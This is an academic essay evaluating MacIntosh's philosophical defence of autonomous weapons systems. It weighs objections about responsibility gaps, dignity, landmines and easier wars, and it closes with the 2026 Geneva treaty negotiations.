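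Other critics fear that delegation would ease people's consciences too much. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, warns that AI can work as a "moral car wash". Layers of computation and confidence scores let leaders feel that a procedure authorised the violence and that they do not have to take responsibility for it. Filler regards guilt and hesitation as restraints on violence, and moral injury as partly a sign that people still take killing as seriously as they should. But Filler is not against using AI, and argues that a commander who refuses a system that would spare civilians also has dirty hands.

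Case e begins with crippling trauma, from which anyone would want to protect a soldier. MacIntosh then extends the argument to commanders who would merely have "a less troubled conscience". Filler's objection is much stronger against this extension, because a troubled conscience may make a commander check the target again.

Renic and Schwarz, who list MacIntosh's chapter among the defences of AWS they oppose, look to history for evidence of what happens when people kill through a system. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described how authority, routine and dehumanisation weaken moral restraint. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by counting bodies, and troops came to see anyone in loose black clothing as a potential enemy. Renic and Schwarz's examples show that calm, methodical killing can be as wrong as killing in a rage, so taking emotion out of war will not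 necessarily make it more humane. They do not claim that AWS are morally close to the worst atrocities they discuss. But people did this killing without autonomous weapons, so it is hard to tell from the history how much difference the weapons would make.

Experiments test more directly whether delegation loosens restraint. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so lying was profitable. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. When they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting, about 75 per cent were. When they only had to set the machine's goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16 per cent were. Cheating for small sums is very different from killing, and MacIntosh's ideal commander would not be tempted. But the pattern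 is worrying for real commanders, because people behaved worst when they could get what they wanted without spelling it out, and a commander who gives a weapon a broad objective is in a similar position.

### A machine without a conscience

MacIntosh would like to delegate to a machine that is "morally discerning but morally conscienceless". His 2016 article makes it doubtful that such a machine could answer for what it did. There, MacIntosh holds that a machine, rather than its makers or users, is accountable only when it can genuinely choose its own ends. It would have to be a full moral agent, which involves four conditions:

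1. It can make choices because they are arguably right.
2. It can justify its choices and respond to objections.
3. It can learn morally from other agents and from its own experience.
4. It is disposed to have ends of its own, which makes it a being that others must take into account.

MacIntosh is less sure whether the machine must also have feelings. It might only need to avoid ends that interfere with other people's. But if the machine cannot suffer when its plans fail, perhaps nobody has to accommodate those plans, and he concludes that a fully moral and legal agent "must care".

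MacIntosh gives a partial answer in a footnote. Some jobs, such as nursing the dying, require feelings, but others may be done better without them. His example is a necessary killing done "coldly" and without guilt. He also argues that nobody has to master all of morality, because people divide moral work among themselves as they do other work. A machine without a conscience could then be a specialist, good at one kind of decision without being a full moral agent.

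This makes the machine possible but leaves a dilemma about who answers for its killings. A machine that cares about nothing cannot answer for them, so the people who sent it must, and they may have good reason for a troubled conscience. A machine that does care might be able to answer for its killings, but killing could then injure it as it injures people. If so, using it to spare a soldier that injury, as in case e, would create another victim.

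### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a related argument in *Killer Robots* (2007), which is missing from the chapter's reference list. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender, and asks who should stand trial. Simpson and Müller (2015) set out his reasoning in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. The designers built the aircraft to learn and act in ways they could not predict, so it seems unfair to blame them. The commander is no more responsible than she would be for a soldier who disobeyed her. Nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. By the time a machine could suffer, it would probably have moral value of its own, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would just put a different being with moral value at risk.

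Sparrow concludes that there would be a *responsibility gap*, a wrongful death for which nobody could fairly be blamed. The laws of war require that someone be responsible for killings, so he thinks it wrong to use weapons that would regularly leave such gaps.

MacIntosh outlines a reply to Sparrow in a footnote, without naming him. The commander answers for her decision to delegate. She is to blame if she knowingly gives authority to someone likely to commit an atrocity, or to a machine whose design makes it highly unpredictable. But she may be right to accept some risk that a soldier will lose his mind, or that a design flaw will have a similar effect, if she thinks the odds are very small relative to the moral gain.

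Simpson and Müller strengthen this reply with Sparrow's own comparison of AWS to child soldiers, who have too much autonomy to be mere tools and too little to be fully responsible. But when the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, sends children to kill, its leader, Joseph Kony, is clearly responsible, along with the other adults who arm and direct the children. In the same way, anyone who gives a nearly autonomous machine a job it is not competent to do is responsible for the result.

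Schieman argues that military law already works like this. Commanders can be liable for what they should have known about their troops as well as what they did know. Schieman's example is Steven Green, an American soldier who took part in the rape and murder of an Iraqi girl and killed her family. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. He was responsible for his crime, but his superiors were also to blame for leaving him in a position to commit it.

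Green gave his superiors plenty of warning, but a weapon that learns might pass every reasonable test and then fail in a way that nobody foresaw. It would be harsh to blame a commander who had checked it carefully, and Schieman's answer to the charge of unfairness is "so much the worse for fairness". Simpson and Müller give a better answer by accepting a narrower gap. Engineers do not have to build a bridge that could survive any flood. If a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame. Similarly, a weapon might meet a demanding standard of reliability and still kill, say, one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, and those deaths, though tragic, might be nobody's fault.

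Simpson and Müller attach two conditions that are missing from MacIntosh's footnote. The weapons must put the other side's civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and their makers must reduce that risk as far as technology allows. A commander who only weighs the odds against the moral gain could accept extra danger to foreign civilians for a quicker victory, which Simpson and Müller would not allow.

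### Drone squads, grenades and live trials

Case f may look like an attempt to create a responsibility gap on purpose. Members of a firing squad do not know who fired the fatal shot, which spares each of them some guilt. MacIntosh imagines a squad of drone operators who each launch an AWS at the same target. If they could monitor and recall their drones, they could work out whose was most likely to kill. That operator might pull out, then the next, in "a regress of yank-backs" that could leave the target alive. Or the last operator might find out too late, or one might knowingly carry on, and that operator would face the guilt alone. MacIntosh concludes that the operators should not use any opportunity to recall their drones.

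But the squad hides only which drone caused the death. Everyone can still know who ordered it and who took part, and all of those people can answer for it. If the order were criminal, though, the same arrangement would make it easier for each operator to go along with it. Case f is also a weaker argument against recall than MacIntosh suggests. Operators start yanking back their drones because they discover whose drone will kill. An officer who didn't know whose it was could keep the power to recall every drone at once, in case a child walked up to the target.

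In case g, MacIntosh thinks a killing can be less bad if it is more random. Suppose you must stop a small number of people in a room to save a large number elsewhere. You could throw in a grenade, or you could run around at superhuman speed, pushing pieces of shrapnel into people one at a time. The injuries would be the same, with some people dead, some maimed and others only temporarily hurt. But if you placed the shrapnel yourself, you would have to choose who got which piece, and MacIntosh thinks that is worse. Over a large open area, an AWS could serve the same purpose as the grenade by attacking targets of opportunity, so its user would make only one morally questionable decision.

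The comparison depends on everyone in the room being morally equal as a target. If you know that one man is a father, another is a psychopath and a third is unlikely to harm anyone again, MacIntosh says you should choose individually. This condition is hard to combine with case k, because the more a weapon can detect about the people in front of it, the less often they will seem equal. An AWS also doesn't choose at random just because its user doesn't know whom it will attack. Its software might consistently pick the people who are easiest to detect, and the choice would be a fair lottery only if the designers had programmed it that way.

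Robot training (case j) raises a different problem of fairness. In this case, an army has to test an unfinished robot in a real battle. A human in charge could act on a scruple, but MacIntosh thinks it may be better to let the robot learn. Once it makes good moral decisions, the army can copy what it has learned into other robots and improve many later decisions.

Renic and Schwarz object that making improvements of this kind often leads to deaths. An example that Simpson and Müller take from the philosopher James Lenman helps explain why the later benefits may not justify those deaths. In it, 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so we should expect 40 deaths. A policy that halved everyone's risk would reduce this to 20. A policy that almost eliminated the risk for 19 million people, but made it five times as high for the other million, would reduce it to 11. The second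 policy still seems objectionable, because it puts some people in greater danger to make others safer.

Civilians near the robot's first battle are like the million people whose risk goes up. If the unfinished robot is more dangerous to them than human soldiers would be, it fails Simpson and Müller's test, no matter how many people later versions save. The commander who sent it could not then say that the deaths were nobody's fault.

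## Answers to those who want a ban

A reader could accept all twelve cases so far and still think that nobody should be killed by a machine. On this view, such a killing is wrong because of how the victim dies, no matter how many lives it saves.

### Death by machine

MacIntosh names Christof Heyns, who reported on autonomous weapons to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, as one of his opponents. Schwarz and Renic, the critics of systematic killing mentioned earlier, take Heyns and like-minded writers to mean that human life makes sense only within human relations. On this view, a machine stands outside those relations and cannot understand what it takes from the person it kills. Asaro's objection is closer to a legal one. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, quote his view that due process includes a right "to make an appeal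 to informed human rationality and understanding", which nobody can make to a machine. Wendell Wallach, another writer on the ethics of robots, calls killing by machine *malum in se*, or wrong in itself.

MacIntosh doubts that death by robot is bad in itself, but first argues that this would not settle the matter. Pain is always bad in itself, yet someone trapped in a burning building should grab the hot doorknob to get out. Death by robot could likewise be bad in itself and still be the lesser evil. This is a good reply to anyone who rules it out absolutely, as Rosert and Sauer (2019) do in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* when they hold that only humans should ever make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. It is a weaker reply to someone who thinks that death by machine is a grave wrong that only a great good could outweigh. Also, the person who grabs the doorknob is both the one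 burned and the one saved, whereas in war one person suffers the indignity and others benefit. MacIntosh's other example, injuring someone in self-defence, is closer to war, but war also involves killing soldiers who are not attacking anyone, such as those asleep in a barracks.

MacIntosh then describes four cases. In one, Islamic State fighters are about to overrun your village, and your only defence is an automatic sentry gun. Nearly everyone would switch it on. But since there is no alternative, the case shows only that it can be permissible overall for a robot to kill. You could switch on the sentry and still think it would be better to have a person at the gun.

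In another case, you are about to fall into enemy hands and can choose between a quick death from a machine and a slow beheading. You would choose the machine, but the people an AWS attacks do not get a choice. The case also varies the speed of death, so to test whether being killed by a machine matters, we would have to compare the machine with an equally quick bullet from a comrade.

MacIntosh has an argument that would apply even then. A human killer could take pity on you and refuses to, so you die knowing that someone thinks you unworthy of mercy. A machine feels no contempt, and being killed by one is more like dying in a natural disaster. He grants that people may sometimes prefer a human, as when a loving spouse could give them a gentle death. The argument has some force, but somebody sent the machine and could have taken pity too, so a victim who takes comfort in thinking that nobody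 is killing her is mistaken.

The remaining cases concern the dignity of other people. Perhaps a murder victim's dignity requires the murderer's death, and only a robot can reach him. Or perhaps people who do monstrous things lose any right to a dignified death, and a robot could spare a decent person from executing them. The first case assumes that dignity can require a death, which many opponents of capital punishment reject. The second treats death by robot as a fitting penalty, so it assumes that dying this way is degrading and cannot show that it isn't. Neither case fits most of the people an AWS would attack. A conscript in a trench has usually not murdered anyone, and a weapon that recognises uniforms or vehicles cannot distinguish the soldiers who have.

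MacIntosh also asks why harm from a robot should be any worse than help from one. If you were dying of thirst and a drone dropped bottled water to whoever was in the hottest part of the desert, you would drink it without worrying that a machine had picked you. But helping and killing need different justifications, partly because you can refuse the water. A stranger may leave money on your doorstep without knowing who you are or giving a reason, but may not take your money that way.

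MacIntosh recognises that people might want a chance to talk the machine out of killing them. He replies that a suitably programmed machine might listen, refer them to a human, or just kill them, and that human killers vary in the same way. This is a fair answer for battle, where soldiers seldom hear the enemy out. But the chapter's subtitle also covers autonomous weapons in peacetime, and the answer is less convincing for policing, because a suspect has a right to a hearing even if some officers ignore it.

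### Respect for an enemy

MacIntosh concludes that "dignity is a luxury", which must sometimes give way to more pressing needs. But he also makes a concession that could considerably weaken his case. He says an army that wants to win the peace as well as the war may do better to respect the enemy's own idea of dignity, which may mean not using robots to kill. There may even be a moral duty to respect adversaries' spiritual opinions even when they are wrong, and to accept some personal risk in doing so.

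Critics still have to explain what about autonomous weapons offends dignity. Kahn, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, points out that they have struggled to agree on a relevant feature that all such weapons share and nothing else has. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, starts from Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, so that what we do to him is a response to him and not just to the situation. If an autonomous weapon decides to attack, nobody stands in that relation to the target. But Sparrow recognizes that this objection holds only if the robot does the killing. If the robot is just a tool, the killer is the officer who launches it, and she may respect her target as much as a missile officer does when firing at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away.

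Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the disrespect it expresses. What counts as disrespect depends partly on shared understandings. One survey found strong public hostility to robots that are allowed to kill. Sparrow takes this to mean that most people think such robots treat their victims like vermin. He admits that this foundation is weaker than critics might like, but thinks it is strong enough to support a ban.

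The survey is weak evidence for that reading. People may be hostile because they expect robots to malfunction or shoot civilians, and a reliable weapon would address that fear. Conventions also change, and people who grew up with armed robots might not find them insulting. Still, it is hard for MacIntosh to dismiss Sparrow, because he concedes that an enemy's idea of dignity can bind us in principle. If so, a commander has a reason not to use robots to kill for as long as her enemies regard it as an insult, whether or not the insult has any deeper basis.

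Skerker and colleagues look for a basis that does not depend on opinion. In their account, soldiers may normally kill enemy soldiers without wronging them because of a kind of bargain. The soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked by the other side and gain permission to attack in return. But soldiers can give this permission only to someone who can bear duties, which requires understanding what a human life is worth. A machine has no projects of its own and no death to fear, so it lacks this understanding however well it follows the rules. An officer who sends a machine to kill is like an accountant who has permission to read a client's papers and passes them on to another firm.

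Skerker and colleagues grant that their complaint does not apply to a simple weapon, which is a mere tool, but only to one sophisticated enough to do the targeting itself. Oddly, an improvement that led a weapon to spare more surrendering soldiers could therefore also make it impermissible. The reason soldiers would accept the bargain on these terms is also unclear. The paper justifies the bargain partly by its benefits to both sides, and a soldier who expected to be safer surrendering to a machine might gladly include machines. Finally, the bargain holds between soldiers of basically just states, so it does not cover the fighters attacking the village, who are liable to be harmed because of what they are doing.

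### Flawed soldiers and oversold machines

Heller, whose attack on the idealised soldier came up earlier, objects that all arguments of this kind would forbid AWS even if the weapons killed fewer civilians. Schwarz and Renic reply that a critic of AWS does not have to think soldiers are good. They argue that states made the laws of war for people, knowing that people are flawed, and that only a person can understand a killing and take responsibility for it.

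Schwarz and Renic are strongest on the evidence. Heller had supported his optimism with a company's claim of 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects, and with a promotional video for a scanner that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Neither product had to work on a battlefield or against an enemy trying to fool it. Schwarz and Renic also describe people using the Maven system to approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. This is a warning about where automation is heading, but also a problem for any treaty that merely requires a human to approve each attack.

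In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) accepts that industry claims deserve suspicion but insists that unpredictable errors are a reason to reject a machine only if soldiers make fewer or less serious ones. He would allow an AWS only in situations where it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do, and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. He thinks the weapons may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a dense city.

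That burden of proof would be a useful addition to MacIntosh's chapter, which discusses what a commander should do given her estimate of the odds but not who has to show that the estimate is sound. Heller is less convincing when he complains that his critics' position, unlike his own, is not falsifiable. Battlefield data could refute his forecast about the weapons, but not his moral claim that what matters is the number of casualties and the amount of suffering.

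### Landmines

The last of the thirteen cases (case m) concerns a remote power installation that only an AWS can protect, because the army has too few people to guard it. MacIntosh calls such cases "Justifiable Landmines", since landmines are the obvious counterexample to a defence of weapons that wait and kill unsupervised. He thinks the fault with mines is that armies lay them with no plan for deactivating them, although anyone can foresee that the fighting will end. Critics, in his view, wrongly blame the fact that no human sets off the explosion. He would accept mines that became harmless over time, or whose owners arranged to switch them off and collect them. Until then, he sees nothing wrong with leaving them to work alone, especially if they are practically certain to harm only the enemy.

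This explains well why mines are so bad after a war. But during the war, near-certainty of harming only the enemy should be a strict requirement, because an ordinary mine can be set off by a child as easily as by a soldier, and a plan to remove it later does not protect the child. The risk of harming the wrong person grows with the long wait, as it does for any weapon that strikes well after its launch. The Ottawa treaty, which Sparrow mentions, bans anti-personnel mines outright, so its members have given up even mines that MacIntosh would approve.

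### Easier wars and unfair fights

The chapter leaves aside the objections that AWS would make war too easy, threaten democracy and make fighting unfair, but MacIntosh answers them in his 2014 paper. He finds the demand for fairness absurd when one side is in the right, because nobody should have to give an unjust enemy a reasonable chance of winning. But he allows that it might sometimes be wise to do without robots, since former enemies may get on better if both can feel that they fought well, and an army that seems invulnerable may provoke suicide attacks. Another objection is that a robot cannot shoot back in self-defence because it has no life to protect. He replies that people may also use force for other reasons, such as defending someone else or recovering stolen land.

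MacIntosh argues that weapons that hunt individuals should threaten dictatorships more than democracies, because killing a dictator can end a dictatorship, while a democracy can always produce another leader. He even suggests letting civilians have them. But an assassin can damage a democracy without ending it. If anyone with a small drone could kill a candidate or a judge, fewer people would want those jobs.

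MacIntosh answers the objection that autonomous weapons would make it too easy to go to war by arguing that it is sometimes too hard. A country that did not have to risk its soldiers could stop atrocities in places where it has little interest of its own. Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, gives the example of Rwanda, where killers murdered at least 500,000 civilians in about 100 days. The United States stayed out because it had lost nineteen servicemen in Somalia the year before. Wood also doubts that autonomous weapons would lead to many more unjust wars. The United States could already conquer several Caribbean countries almost without losses, but other consequences deter it. The deaths of its own soldiers do not seem to deter a government like Russia's anyway.

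The Rwandan example both supports and weakens Wood's case. If nineteen deaths could keep the United States out of Rwanda, fear of casualties does restrain democracies, and it presumably also keeps them out of some wars they ought not to fight. AWS would weaken that restraint whether or not they ought to fight. Sparrow also reports a worry that an intervening state that won't risk its own soldiers, but puts local people in greater danger, seems to value the people it came to save less than its own.

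MacIntosh's optimism depends on who has the weapons. In 2014 he expected that for the foreseeable future they would belong to functioning states that were mostly Western or becoming more so, and he thought trade was already drawing in Russia and China. Small drones might reach other groups, but building the largest weapons takes a massive industrial society, and he argued that only a roughly just society could grow that large.

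MacIntosh's reason for expecting the owners of AWS to be just no longer holds, because a country evidently does not need a massive industrial society to get close to an AWS. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, reports that AI-powered weapons are already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Heller observes that less powerful states develop autonomous weapons with little money or buy them ready-made. However, "AI-powered" covers more than AWS, and the drone in Heller's example from Ukraine flew itself after locking on to a man but may not have chosen him.

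MacIntosh attached a condition to his whole 2014 defence. He imagines a machine that kills only the unjust aggressors whom nothing else can stop, and locks up those who could otherwise be stopped only by killing them. It offers everyone else jobs, apologies, redress, education and therapy, and pays for this by taxing unjust wealth. He writes that he would "take it all back" if he did not think that the people using autonomous weapons systems would mostly belong to a system that emulated the rest of what this machine does. The chapter does not repeat this condition and instead assumes a commander with approvable goals. That assumption is a stipulation about one person, whereas the 2014 condition is a prediction about the world that could turn out to be false.

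### From cases to a treaty

If MacIntosh's cases succeed, they show that it is not always best for a human to decide at the last moment. But they do not settle what a treaty should require, because a treaty has to work for states that misjudge their situation or lie about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states launch an AWS whenever they believe they are in one of the thirteen cases, and that each launch saves five lives on average when they are right and loses ten when they are wrong. Allowing the weapons then does more good than harm only if states are right more than two-thirds of the time. If they are right 60 per cent of the time, a hundred launches save 300 lives and lose 400, even though sixty of the launches are justified.

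A ban could also do badly by this measure. If only careful states obeyed it, it would prevent the justified launches but not the unjustified ones. Negotiators could reduce this problem by adding exceptions, such as the one O'Connell would make for defensive systems like Iron Dome, but careless states could then try to interpret the exceptions too broadly.

MacIntosh's own theory of rational choice could favour a ban, a possibility he does not consider. If the best strategy for states were to renounce AWS and keep to that, then by the reasoning behind resolute choice, a state should leave its weapons unused even when using them would save lives. It would have foreseen such occasions when it made the commitment, so it could not treat one as a reason to reconsider. As with threats, the commitment would lapse if the state had been wrong about the facts, for instance if its rivals had never meant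 to comply.

States are still far from agreeing on any such strategy. They negotiate in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In October 2026 the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed negotiating a treaty and completing a draft by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Halfway through the November conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a ban.

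The conference settled for a weaker mandate on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Mills adds that the United States and Israel also opposed a binding treaty, and gives 2028 as the new target. States can therefore begin drafting rules, but they have not agreed whether the rules will be binding. Any state can also block a requirement for human control, because decisions are made by consensus.
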